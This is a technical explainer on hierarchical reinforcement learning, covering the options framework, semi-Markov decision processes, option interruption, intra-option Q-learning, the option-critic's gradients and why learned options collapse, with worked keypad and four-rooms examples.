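# Hierarchical reinforcement learning: options, feudal hierarchies and the reward each level learns from

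## Reinforcement learning, delayed reward and the case for levels

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an agent learns to make decisions on more than one timescale. A high-level policy occasionally chooses a course of action that may last many steps, such as walking to a door. Low-level policies carry it out by choosing an action at every step. Treating the whole walk as a single choice is called temporal abstraction.

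The main frameworks date from the 1990s: options, feudal hierarchies, hierarchies of abstract machines (HAM) and MAXQ. Ordinary reinforcement learning is slow when rewards come late and rarely, and all four frameworks address this. They differ most in whether every level learns from the reward for the whole task or each level has its own reward.

### States, values and Q-learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each time step it observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. One step later it receives a single number as its reward and enters a new state. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and an expected reward r(s, a) for that action. Both the probability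 and the expected reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this Markov property as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, discounted by how far off they are:

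G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the twelfth step adds 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31, to the return.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the values of neighbouring states together:

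Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over all next states s′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Under the best policy, V(s′) is the largest Q-value in s′. An agent that knows these optimal values, Q\*, can act perfectly by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

Q-learning estimates Q\* from experience, without a model of the environment. After each step the agent adjusts one entry in a table:

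Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, and the update closes a fraction α of that gap. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to Q\* with probability 1. Their proof requires bounded rewards, a separate table entry for every state and action, and learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that this last condition is strong, but argue that no method could guarantee the best policy in a random environment under a weaker one. The theorem proves convergence only in the limit and does not establish how long the agent needs.

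Policy-gradient methods, the other large family, adjust the policy directly. The policy is a parameterized function, usually a neural network, and each update shifts its parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. Actions that turn out better than the policy's average in a given state become more probable. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than that average.

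### Late and rare rewards

A reward often arrives long after the decisions that led to it. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of those decisions deserve credit or blame. It becomes harder when the reward is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere, as when the environment gives a reward only for finishing a task. The agent must then find a reward before it has any credit to assign, which is the problem of exploration.

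A keypad lock illustrates both problems. The keypad has four keys, and a code of 12 presses opens the lock. The agent receives a reward of 1 if all 12 presses are right and 0 otherwise, and it gets no feedback along the way. The state is the sequence of keys pressed so far.

An untrained agent presses keys at random and opens the lock with probability (1/4)¹², or once in 16,777,216 attempts on average. After that many attempts, it still has a 37 per cent chance of never having seen the reward. An agent that never repeated a code would only halve the average. Until the first success, the agent learns nothing useful. If every Q-value starts at zero and every reward is zero, every Q-learning update adds zero. Policy gradient methods also make no progress, because all the returns are equal and no action looks better than another. The convergence theorem holds for this task, but it only guarantees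 convergence in the limit of infinitely many attempts.

If the agent has four sub-policies, each of which presses a particular run of four keys, and the code consists of three such runs, the agent has three decisions to make instead of 12. With four choices at each decision, random choice succeeds on average once in 4³ = 64 attempts.

The sub-policies also speed up learning after the first success. Suppose the agent has found the code and keeps repeating it. The first success changes only the Q-value of the twelfth press, because only that press led directly to a reward. On the second run the eleventh press gains value, since it now leads to a state from which the agent expects a reward. One-step Q-learning carries value back by one decision per episode, so it needs about 12 episodes to reach the first press without the sub-policies and about three with them.

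It is generous to assume that the agent repeats the code. An agent that still chooses at random wherever all its Q-values are zero has to find the first 11 presses again by chance, then the first 10, and so on. The flat learner, which has a single policy that decides at every step, would then need about 22.4 million attempts in total, and the learner with sub-policies would need 84. However, flat learners don't have to use one-step updates. Many algorithms carry a reward back over several steps at once, and compared with those, the saving in credit assignment is smaller than the reduction from 12 to three.

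All of this assumes that the right sub-policies exist. Of the 256 possible runs of four keys, someone or something has picked four that include the ones the code needs. The table shows how much depends on that selection for an agent that picks uniformly at random among its available choices.

| Choices on offer at each decision | Chance of opening the lock at random |
|---|---|
| Four single keys | 1 in 16.8 million |
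| Four suitable sub-policies | 1 in 64 |
| All 256 four-key runs | 1 in 16.8 million |
| Four suitable sub-policies and the four single keys | about 1 in 500 |
| Four useless sub-policies and the four single keys | 1 in 69 billion |

Offering the agent every four-key run brings no gain, because it makes fewer decisions but each is correspondingly harder. The gain therefore comes entirely from knowledge about the task that the sub-policies already contain. Wrong knowledge does harm, and adding four useless sub-policies to the keys makes the lock about 4,000 times harder to open than with the keys alone. If the agent can choose only from sub-policies and one of the runs it needs is missing, it can never open the lock. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, that a hierarchy helps to the extent that it fits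 the problem, and that a badly matched one can slow learning or rule out the best behaviour. The keypad arithmetic doesn't show whether hierarchies bring such gains in practice.

Twelve decisions is very few by current standards. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys credit assignment in the training of large language models, where the only reward often comes at the end, for a correct answer or a finished task. These models choose one token (a word or part of one) at a time. A solution to a mathematics problem runs from about 500 tokens to more than 30,000. An agent that browses the web or repairs software may take 10 to 100 turns or more, and its runs routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Some widely used training methods give every token in a run the same advantage. Zhang reports that this works tolerably for short runs, but that in a long run a single wrong tool call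 at the third turn brings the same penalty on dozens of correct later actions. Language models do not start from random play, so they find a first success far more easily than the agent at the keypad. Their difficulty is mostly with assigning credit, which Zhang describes as doubly hierarchical because it involves finding which turn mattered and which tokens mattered within that turn.

### Two levels and the semi-Markov decision process

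In the usual two-level arrangement, the high-level policy observes the state and chooses either a sub-policy or a subgoal, which is a state or condition for the low level to reach. The low-level policy then chooses primitive actions, which each last one time step, until a stopping condition is met, such as reaching the subgoal or completing a fixed number of steps. Then the high-level policy observes the new state and chooses again. The high-level policy is also called the manager or planner, and the low-level policy the worker or executor. An option, the most common formal version of a sub-policy, consists of a low-level policy, a set of states where it may start, and a rule for when it stops.

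An ordinary MDP does not describe the high-level policy's problem, because one choice may take three steps and another 300. The model that does is the semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), a decision problem in which each choice may last a variable number of steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, list four parts:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions, which here are the high-level choices;
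- for each state and choice, the expected discounted reward that accumulates while the choice is in force;
- for each state and choice, a joint probability distribution over the next state and the time it takes to get there.

Q-learning carries over with one change. Suppose the high-level policy makes choice o in state s, and the choice runs for k steps and ends in state s′. The update is

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

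where r is now the discounted sum of the rewards along the way, r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ. The factor γᵏ takes the place of γ because the next decision lies k steps in the future. On the keypad with γ = 0.9, the last sub-policy earns its reward on its fourth press, so choosing it is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. The middle choice is worth 0.9⁴ × 0.729 = 0.478, and the first 0.9⁴ × 0.478 = 0.314, which is what the flat learner eventually computes for the first key. If the high-level policy discounted by γ once per choice, a sub-policy that dawdled for 100 steps on the way to a later reward would look as good as one that reached the same state in four.

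Sutton and colleagues report that, for a fixed set of sub-policies, this form of Q-learning converges under conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning. When the low level is still learning, the same high-level choice can lead to one place early in training and another later, so the probabilities in the SMDP change while the high level is learning. This non-stationarity recurs in almost every method that trains several levels together.

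Sutton and colleagues also showed how values spread through an SMDP, using a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. The agent can step in four directions, and each step goes as intended with probability 2/3. For each room they supplied two finished sub-policies, each leading to one of the room's two hallways. They then planned by repeatedly sweeping the Bellman equation over all states. With primitive actions, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per sweep, and after two sweeps most of the grid still had a value of zero. With the hallway sub-policies, values spread room by room and covered the whole grid in two sweeps. The goal was itself a hallway, which they call a particularly favourable case. When they moved it to the middle of a room, the planner could not solve the task with the hallway sub-policies alone and also needed the primitive actions.

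Hierarchy helps an agent learn faster, but it does not improve the best performance the agent can achieve. Primitive actions alone are enough to express an optimal policy for any MDP, and an agent restricted to sub-policies may be unable to match it. Klissarov and colleagues describe the tradeoff as giving up some final performance to learn from less data.

### Which reward for which level

The keypad's sub-policies were given in advance. If the low level has to learn them, it needs a reward, which could be either the task reward or a local reward. The environment gives the task reward for the whole task. A local reward is defined inside the agent for one level or one subtask, and is also called a pseudo-reward or an intrinsic reward.

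Local rewards are useful because they come early and often. Suppose a low-level policy receives a reward whenever it presses the right run of four keys. Random pressing produces that run once in 256 attempts on average, so three such policies would need about 768 attempts in total for each to succeed once. If they learn only from the task reward, the first success again takes about 16.8 million attempts. The task reward is also a noisy training signal for a low-level policy, which may press its own four keys correctly and earn nothing because a later run was wrong.

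Local rewards can encourage the wrong behavior. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. In a hierarchy with local rewards, the same problem can arise at every level below the top. A person or a learning process has to choose what each low-level policy is rewarded for, and a policy that earns all of its local reward may still contribute nothing to the task or even interfere with it.

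Hierarchical methods differ in which reward each level learns from. Some use the task reward at every level, so that no level can earn more reward by making the agent do worse at the task. Feudal hierarchies reward the low level for reaching the subgoal that the high level chose, and hide the task reward from it. In MAXQ, a designer divides the task into subtasks and can attach a separate reward to each. Another approach is to build no explicit hierarchy and train a single flat learner on the task reward, expecting any useful structure to form inside its network.

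## Options: choosing among sub-policies by the task's reward

Sutton and colleagues developed the options framework in 1999 as the smallest extension of reinforcement learning that allows actions to last more than one time step. They kept the MDP's states, primitive actions and rewards, and gave the agent a set of sub-policies to choose from. The agent values each sub-policy as it values an action, by the task reward expected after choosing it. The framework does not specify how many levels a hierarchy should have, how to simplify the state, or where the sub-policies come from.

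### The three parts of an option

An option consists of three parts, usually written ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- the initiation set I, which contains the states where the agent may start the option;
- the policy π, which gives the probability of each primitive action in each state while the option runs;
- the termination condition β, which gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops on arriving there.

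When the agent takes an option, π selects a primitive action, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the option stops there with probability β(s′). Otherwise, π selects the next action, and this repeats until the option stops. The agent then chooses again among the options available in the current state. An option for opening a door might have an initiation set of all states where a door is present, a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, and a β that equals 1 once the door is open.

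The initiation set I and the termination condition β let the designer define an option's policy for only some states. For example, a robot's docking policy only has to cover states where the battery charger is in sight if I contains just those states and β is 1 once the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger.

A primitive action is also an option. Its initiation set contains every state in which the action is available, its policy always selects that action, and its β is 1 everywhere, so it stops after one step. The agent can therefore choose between "walk to the door" and "step left" by comparing their values directly.

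In a Markov option, π and β depend only on the current state. Some useful options require more information. An option that terminates after 50 steps requires a step count, and a fixed run of four presses on the keypad lock, if the agent may start it at any point in the code, requires a count of the keys already pressed in that run. Sutton and colleagues call an option semi-Markov if its π and β may depend on everything that has happened since the option began, but on nothing earlier. Running two Markov options in sequence usually produces a semi-Markov option, because the action in a given state may depend on whether the first option has finished.

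The definition is still in use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) builds a safety method on the same triple and two-level decision process.

### An MDP with options is an SMDP

The high-level policy's decision problem is a semi-Markov decision process if the agent chooses only among a fixed set of options and runs each one until it stops. This is the framework's basic theorem, and it holds for any MDP and any fixed set of options.

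The proof shows that an MDP with options has the four parts of an SMDP. The MDP supplies the states, and the options take the place of the actions. The other two parts are the expected reward of each choice and the joint distribution of the next state and the duration, both of which may depend only on the choice and the state in which the agent makes it. Options meet this requirement because the environment's response depends only on the current state and action, and because π and β use nothing from before the option began. Sutton and colleagues concede that the result follows almost directly from the definitions, and note that Ronald Parr had proved a very similar one in detail in a 1998 thesis. They state it as a theorem to make its conditions explicit. The theorem does not cover options whose policies change during learning, or an agent that abandons an option partway.

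To plan with options, an agent needs a model of what each one does. The model has a reward part and a transition part. The reward part is the expected discounted reward while the option runs, where k is the random number of steps it takes:

r(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ ]

The transition part combines where the option ends with how long it takes to get there:

P(s′ | s, o) = Σ γᵏ × (probability that o stops in s′ after exactly k steps)

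The sum runs over all durations k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose an option always ends in the same hallway, after three steps half the time and after five steps otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the transition part is 0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.590, or about 0.66. This is the expected discounted value, when the option starts, of one unit of value in the hallway, not the probability of ending there, which is 1.

Because the model already contains the discount, the Bellman equation over options needs no separate γ. Let O be the set of options, and V_O(s) the highest expected return from state s for an agent that chooses only from O. Then

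V_O(s) = max [ r(s, o) + Σ P(s′ | s, o) V_O(s′) ]

The maximum is over the options available in s, and the sum runs over all states s′. For a primitive action, P is the ordinary transition probability times γ, so the equation reduces to the Bellman equation for actions. A planner can therefore treat options and actions alike. If it starts with any guess at the values and repeatedly applies the equation to every state, the values converge to V_O. If the models are correct, an agent that follows the resulting plan achieves the predicted value. Sutton and colleagues point out that this guarantee generally fails for planners that merge several states into one, even with correct models.

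SMDP Q-learning learns the same values without models. Its target, r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′), uses only task rewards and is a single sample of the quantity that the Bellman equation averages.

### Planning and learning in four rooms

The four-room grid shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of options. When a step goes astray, the agent moves in one of the other three directions with equal probability. If a wall blocks the move, the agent stays where it is. Sutton and colleagues wrote eight hallway options, each of which follows a shortest path through its room to a target hallway while keeping the risk of stumbling into the room's other hallway low. Each option's initiation set consists of the room's cells and that other hallway, since the agent may be entering through it. The option's termination probability β is 0 inside the room and 1 everywhere else.

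With the goal in a hallway, the options spread values room by room, because an option's model links every cell in a room directly to a hallway. Each sweep also took less computation. A cell has four primitive actions with up to four possible outcomes each, so updating its value means evaluating up to 16 terms. With options, there are normally only four terms, because the cell has two hallway options with two possible outcomes each.

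Sutton and colleagues placed the goal in the middle of a room and gave the planner both the hallway options and the primitive actions. For the first two sweeps, only the primitive actions made progress, and accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per sweep. Once these values reached a hallway, the options spread them from room to room. By the fourth sweep the values were close to correct everywhere, whereas primitive actions alone would have reached only the cells within three steps of the goal. Intermediate values were sometimes based on poor plans. On the third sweep, a cell in the corner of the goal's room received a value based on going up to the hallway and back down to the goal, which a more direct route replaced on the fourth sweep.

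Sutton and colleagues also ran SMDP Q-learning on both versions of the task. The agent started in the upper-left corner, chose at random 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise took the option with the highest estimated value. Agents with hallway options reached the goal much sooner, even in the first episode. The gain in the first episode must come from exploration, because the agent has not yet received a reward to learn from. A random choice between hallways carries the agent across a room, while random single steps mostly cancel out.

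With the goal in a hallway, agents with options kept their lead throughout the experiment. With the goal in the middle of a room, the agent with only hallway options ended up worst, because it could do no better than run back and forth between hallways until a random slip landed it on the goal. The agent with both hallway options and primitive actions kept a smaller lead over the flat learner.

Part of the advantage that later researchers reported for options in such grids may have come from experience replay, which means storing past steps and running the learning updates on them again. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, examined a common experimental design in which an agent discovers subgoals during learning and trains options for them by replay. In their version of the four-room grid, three agents used ordinary Q-learning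 for 20 episodes. The first then carried on unchanged. The second received the correct doorway subgoals and trained options for them by replay. The third created no options and spent the same number of replay updates on its ordinary Q-values. Both replay agents improved markedly over the first agent, and by the same amount, so options added no benefit beyond replay in this test.

### What a restricted set of options leaves out

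An agent that can choose only from O may never find the best policy for the MDP. SMDP Q-learning converges to the best policy over O, whose value V_O can be lower than V\*, the best value that any policy can achieve. *Hierarchical Optimal Control of MDPs*, an early overview by McGovern, Precup and colleagues, says that V_O is typically lower. With hallway options alone, for example, no option stops at a goal in the middle of a room. Later papers call the best policy over O hierarchically optimal, meaning that it is as good as any policy the given hierarchy can express.

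Adding every primitive action to O makes V_O equal to V\*, however bad the other options are. V_O is at least as high as V\* because any policy over primitive actions is then also a policy over O. It cannot be higher because every policy over options ultimately chooses primitive actions.

This guarantee covers the final policy but not the time it takes to find it. On the keypad, adding the four single keys to four suitable sub-policies lowered the chance of a first success from 1 in 64 to about 1 in 500. Sutton and colleagues also cite a 1998 result by Milos Hauskrecht and others that more options can slow planning by value iteration if the initial values are too optimistic. In some problems, the agent cannot list the primitive actions at all because there are infinitely many, as with a vehicle that can move in any direction.

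### Interrupting an option

Interruption recovers part of the lost value without adding options to the set. So far the agent has run every option until it terminates, but it can use the values it has already computed to decide at each step whether to stop early. Suppose a high-level policy μ has option values Q(s, o) and state values V(s). While option o is running, the agent compares Q(s, o), the value of continuing, with V(s), the value of letting μ choose again. If Q(s, o) is lower, the agent stops the option and μ chooses again.

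Sutton and colleagues proved that interrupting in this way never lowers the value of any state. The value of a state strictly rises if an agent starting there has some chance of interrupting an option. The theorem holds for any MDP, any set of options and any μ that chooses options based on the current state. The agent doesn't have to interrupt at every opportunity, so it can interrupt only in states where it knows the values well.

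The proof begins with an agent that can interrupt only its first option and then follows μ without interrupting. On runs without an interruption, nothing changes. On the others, the agent's expected return from the point of interruption is V(s) instead of the smaller Q(s, o), so its overall expected return cannot fall. The same reasoning applies to interrupting the second option, then the third, and in the limit all of them.

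Their main example is a navigation task in a continuous plane. Each primitive action is a movement of length 0.01 in any direction, and every step gives a reward of −1, so the best policy reaches the goal in the fewest steps. Seven landmarks are scattered over the plane, one of them at the goal. Each has a controller that steers straight towards it from anywhere inside a surrounding circle. The controller is an option whose initiation set is the circle, and it stops when the agent reaches the landmark. The best policy that runs each controller to its end goes from landmark to landmark and takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent turns towards a later landmark as soon as that has a higher value than continuing, which cuts the corners and reduces the total to 474. The best policy in primitive actions takes 425. Interruption removes 126 of the 175 excess steps with no new planning, but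 it cannot remove them all because every controller still heads straight for some landmark.

The gain from interrupting can be larger when an option ends in an inconvenient state. In another of their examples, the agent has to move a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings the mass to rest at 1, and another brings it to rest at 2 from any position beyond 0.5. If the agent runs both options to the end, the mass nearly stops halfway and the task takes over 200 steps. If it can interrupt the first option, it switches to the second while the mass is still moving and needs only 121 steps.

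Sutton, Singh and colleagues, in *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, applied the method to a problem too large to solve with primitive actions. A plane has to observe as many sites as it can and return to base before its fuel runs out. It earns a reward for a site only if the sky there is clear, and the weather at each site changes at random. If each continuous variable is divided into 100 levels, the problem has about 24.3 billion combinations of state and action. Options that fly to a particular site or back to base reduce this to 874,800, few enough for an exact solution. Over 100 simulated missions, the policy with interruption earned significantly more reward than the one that completed every flight. The policy without interruption still beat a planner that assumed the weather would stay the same, searched exhaustively for the best tour, and replanned whenever the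 weather changed. Interruption helps in this task because a site can cloud over while the plane is on its way there.

An agent may also check for interruption at every step and always follow the option with the highest value. Each option may then run for only one step, but the options still help because planning with them can find good values faster than planning with primitive actions. Checking at every step takes more computation, and Klissarov and colleagues describe a compromise in which the agent checks only every few steps.

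With interruption, the agent drops an option as soon as it estimates that another choice will earn more task reward, whatever the option's policy was trained to do. How well this works depends on the accuracy of those estimates, and it can only cut an option short, not improve its policy. The theorem also assumes that the options are fixed. When the agent learns their termination conditions from the task reward, it may end up stopping every option after one step, which is a problem for methods that train every level on that reward.

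### Learning about options that the agent is not running

SMDP Q-learning wastes experience. An option that runs for 20 steps produces one update, for the state where it began. But if the option is Markov, the agent could have started it in any state along the way that belongs to its initiation set, and would have acted the same way from there. The same steps may also match what other options would have done.

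Intra-option Q-learning makes use of all this. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent updates every option whose policy would have chosen the action it took:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γU(s′, o) − Q(s, o) ]

U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′) max Q(s′, o′)

U is the expected value of arriving in s′ while following option o. It weights the option's own value in s′ by 1 − β(s′), the probability that the option continues, and the value of the best option available in s′ by β(s′), the probability that it stops. If both of a room's hallway options would move right in a cell, a single step right from that cell updates three entries: one for the primitive action and one for each hallway option.

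Sutton and colleagues proved that the estimates converge with probability 1 to the best values achievable with the set O, provided that the options are Markov with deterministic policies and the agent takes every primitive action in every state infinitely often. The result holds whichever options the agent runs, even if it runs none. To prove it, they showed that the expected update reduces the largest error by at least a factor of γ, then applied a general convergence theorem. They left options with random policies to later work. Options that depend on their own history, such as those with a time limit, generally still have to run to the end before the agent can learn from them.

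Sutton, Precup and Singh, in *Intra-Option Learning about Temporally Abstract Actions*, tested intra-option learning in the four rooms, with small random penalties for every move. Their agent chose only primitive actions, at random, and never ran a hallway option, so SMDP Q-learning would have learned nothing about those options. The intra-option estimates still approached the correct values. In a second experiment the agent could also run the options, and the intra-option method learned faster than both SMDP Q-learning and a variant that also updates the primitive actions taken while an option runs. The agent can learn option models in the same way, correcting them after every step instead of waiting for an option to end.

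Learning more from each step does not help an agent reach its first reward sooner. An agent that presses single keys at random on the keypad lock still needs about 16.8 million attempts to open it, however many options it updates. An experiment can therefore measure the benefit for credit assignment separately from the benefit for exploration.

*A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions* (Kotamreddy and Machado, 2025) tested eigenoptions in grids of four and nine rooms. Eigenoptions are options trained on local rewards that an algorithm derives from how the environment's states connect. Earlier work had used them mainly for exploration. When the agent also learned values for them by intra-option Q-learning, it reached the goal faster in nearly all the layouts tested. To remove the exploration benefit, Kotamreddy and Machado then allowed the agent only primitive actions during training and, after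 each episode, tested how fast it reached the goal with the options available. Eigenoptions at first spread credit much faster than options leading to doorways, but the agent sometimes kept taking roundabout routes for longer with eigenoptions.

These results are for options supplied in advance and values stored in a table. When the agent discovered the options while learning, its average gain in the nine-room grid was much less clear. In most runs it did better than an agent that used the options only to explore, but in a few it did much worse, because it jumped from option to option and passed close to the goal without taking the few single steps needed to reach it. Overrating an option does more damage than overrating an action because the agent follows an option for many steps. With neural networks and images as input, the gain was slight in nine rooms and absent in four.

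### The reward for the options themselves

None of the three parts of an option is a reward. Jong and colleagues criticize this, arguing that an option is defined as the solution to a subtask rather than the subtask itself, so the framework does not separate the benefit of posing a good subtask from the benefit of having already solved it. At the high level, planning, SMDP Q-learning, intra-option learning and interruption all evaluate options by the task reward. The framework does not specify what the low level learns from. In most of the 1999 experiments, the designer supplied the options and they stayed fixed.

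Sutton and colleagues did propose a way to train options. The designer picks a set of states in which the option has to stop and gives each of them a subgoal value g, which measures how desirable it is to stop there. The option's policy then learns to maximize

E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ g(s′) ]

where s′ is the state in which the option stops. The agent can learn such a policy by ordinary Q-learning, with γg(s′) replacing the usual estimate of future value whenever a step ends in one of the stopping states. For each hallway option they set g to 1 at the target hallway and to 0 at all other states outside the room. Moving at random, the agent learned all eight options from the same stream of experience, and the learned values approached the correct ones.

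The rewards r₁ to rₖ in this formula are task rewards, so the subgoal value is a local reward added to them, not a replacement. In the experiment, all task rewards were zero, so the policies depended only on g. In the formula, g(s′) takes the place of the exit value, which is the task reward expected after the option ends. If g differs from the exit value, the option may give up task reward to reach a state that is worth less than its subgoal value. The high-level policy can then choose the option less often, if it has a better choice.

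An agent can also train its options alongside the high-level policy. Jong and colleagues gave an agent the four correct doorway subtasks and let it learn the option policies and the overall task at the same time. It did substantially worse than plain Q-learning. Jong and colleagues attribute the poor result to how the agent explored at the start of learning. Changing option policies also make the high level's problem non-stationary, but this did not seem to be the cause.

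In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) reconsidered what an option's reward should contain, observing that the subtasks in most earlier work had ignored the task reward. Their example is a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway, with the start in one room and a goal worth 1 in the other. Between the start and the hallway is a field where each step gives a reward of −1. They compared two options for reaching the hallway. One learned to take the shortest path, straight through the field. The other learned from the task reward plus a bonus for stopping in the hallway, and went around the field.

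Each option was then available to a planner that also had the primitive actions. Planning was much faster with the option that went around the field than with primitive actions alone, but slower with the shortest-path option, even though that option reached its subgoal perfectly. In both cases the planner eventually found the best policy because it could still use the primitive actions. The paper suggests that the slowdown may come from having five choices to evaluate in each state instead of four, or from the option rarely being part of a good route. The option that went around the field also added a fifth choice, but it made planning faster.

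In this later method, an option's return consists of the task reward along the way, an estimate of the exit value and a bonus for reaching the subgoal. The authors advise against using the exit value alone, because the subtask would then be nearly the same as the main task and its solution would probably add nothing new. A larger bonus gives reaching the subgoal more weight relative to earning task reward. When the value credited to the hallway was 1, the option went around the field, and at 10 its behaviour was intermediate. At 100 it went straight through, because the reward for reaching the hallway outweighed all the penalties on the way.

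## Training every level on the task's reward

An option trained on a subgoal reward can reach its subgoal perfectly and still lose task reward on the way, as happened with the shortest path through the field of penalties. Training every level on the task reward avoids this conflict. If the learning algorithm changes the choice of option, the actions within it and its stopping rule only in directions that raise the expected task return, no level has a separate goal that could conflict with the task.

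Bacon, Harb and Precup built a method on this idea in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016). They object that subgoal methods optimize each option for its own reward and ignore how changing that option affects the rest of the task. In the option-critic, a change to an action's probability within an option is judged by how much it adds to the return of the whole task, including what happens after the option ends. The designer chooses the number of options but doesn't have to supply subgoals or extra rewards.

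### The option-critic's two gradients

In actor-critic methods, one part of the agent (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their values. The option-critic's actor consists of a high-level policy μ and, for each option o, a policy π_o and a termination function β_o. The derivation starts from three values. The value of running option o from state s is an average over the actions the option may take:

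Q(s, o) = Σ π_o(a | s) Q(s, o, a)

The value of taking action a while o is in force is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of arriving in the next state with o still running:

Q(s, o, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) U(s′, o)

U is the value on arrival from intra-option Q-learning, except that V(s′), the expected return when μ chooses afresh in s′, takes the place of the highest option value:

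U(s′, o) = (1 − β_o(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β_o(s′) V(s′)

Now suppose the parameters θ of the option policies change slightly. In state s, option o shifts some probability from one action to another, and the return changes according to the values of those actions. The same parameters also govern later states, so Q(s, o, a) changes as well, through U. Substituting the three equations into each other repeatedly adds up these effects over all later steps. The result is the intra-option policy gradient:

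∇_θ return = Σ w(s, o) Σ ∇_θ π_o(a | s) Q(s, o, a)

The outer sum runs over all pairs of states and options, and the inner sum over actions. The weight w(s, o) is the expected discounted number of steps the agent spends in s while following o. This is the ordinary policy gradient with state-option pairs in place of states.

The termination parameters φ enter through U. Raising β_o(s′) moves probability from continuing to stopping, so U changes at the rate V(s′) − Q(s′, o). If continuing is worth 0.6 and choosing again is worth 0.8, raising β from 0.25 to 0.35 raises U from 0.65 to 0.67. Adding up the effects over later steps gives the termination gradient:

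∇_φ return = − Σ w′(s′, o) ∇_φ β_o(s′) A(s′, o)

A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)

w′(s′, o) is the expected discounted number of times the agent arrives in s′ while running o. A is positive if the running option is worth more than a fresh choice, and the update then makes stopping less likely; if the option is worth less, the update makes stopping more likely. An agent that interrupts its options makes the same comparison while it acts, whereas the option-critic uses it to adjust β gradually.

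Both theorems assume that the options are Markov, that every option can start in every state, and that the policies and termination functions are differentiable. Klissarov and colleagues list later versions that cover more than two levels, options that share parameters, and learned initiation sets. The gradients are exact only if the values are exact, and in practice the critic has to estimate the values, usually by intra-option Q-learning. The critic learns faster than the actor so that its estimates keep up with the changing options.

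Even exact gradients lead only to a local optimum, so a shared reward does not guarantee that the levels learn a good combination of policies. It also does not help with exploration. On the keypad lock, every value and both gradients are zero until the first success.

### First experiments

Bacon and colleagues first tested the option-critic in the four rooms. The goal stayed in the east doorway for 1,000 episodes and then moved to a random cell in the lower right room. One move in three failed and took the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Across 350 runs, the option-critic learned the first task about as fast as two flat learners and recovered faster after the goal moved. When the agent had four or eight options, they were most likely to stop near the doorways, although the method did not mark doorways as subgoals.

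In Pinball, the agent steers a ball through a maze of polygons. The agent loses 5 points of reward for every push and 1 for every step without a push, and gains 10,000 for reaching the target. With two, three or four options, the option-critic found a near-optimal solution within 40 episodes. Bacon and colleagues also trained a deep network with eight options on four Atari games. The network beat the published scores of an early deep Q-learning network, a flat learner, in all but Ms. Pac-Man. With only two options in the submarine game Seaquest, one specialized in moving up and the other in moving down.

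At the time, these results were good evidence that an agent could learn options within a single task without slowing its learning, but weaker evidence that it gained anything from making choices that last several time steps.

### Why learned options collapse

During the Atari experiments, Bacon and colleagues noticed the options getting shorter as training went on. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) found that without a correction the termination probability quickly rose to 100 per cent, so every option lasted one step. Options can shrink in small problems too. In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026) trained the original method in the four rooms for 5,000 episodes and measured an average option length of 1.46 steps.

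Primitive actions alone can express an optimal policy for any MDP. An agent loses no return if it stops its option after every step and chooses the best one again. A hierarchy of one-step options can therefore score as well as any other, so the task reward gives the agent no incentive to learn longer options.

The termination gradient also pushes in this direction. If μ always picks the option with the highest value, V(s′) equals that value. A(s′, o) is then zero for the best option and negative for all the others, so updates can raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. If μ sometimes explores at random, V(s′) is slightly lower than the best option's value, which gives that option a small positive advantage, but errors in the value estimates can easily outweigh it.

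Options can also fail in the opposite way, when one option never stops and grows to cover the whole task. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes such runs. This failure, too, need not lower the return, because a single option's policy can be an optimal flat policy. An early lead for one option may be enough to cause it, because the option that μ chooses most often also gets the most training.

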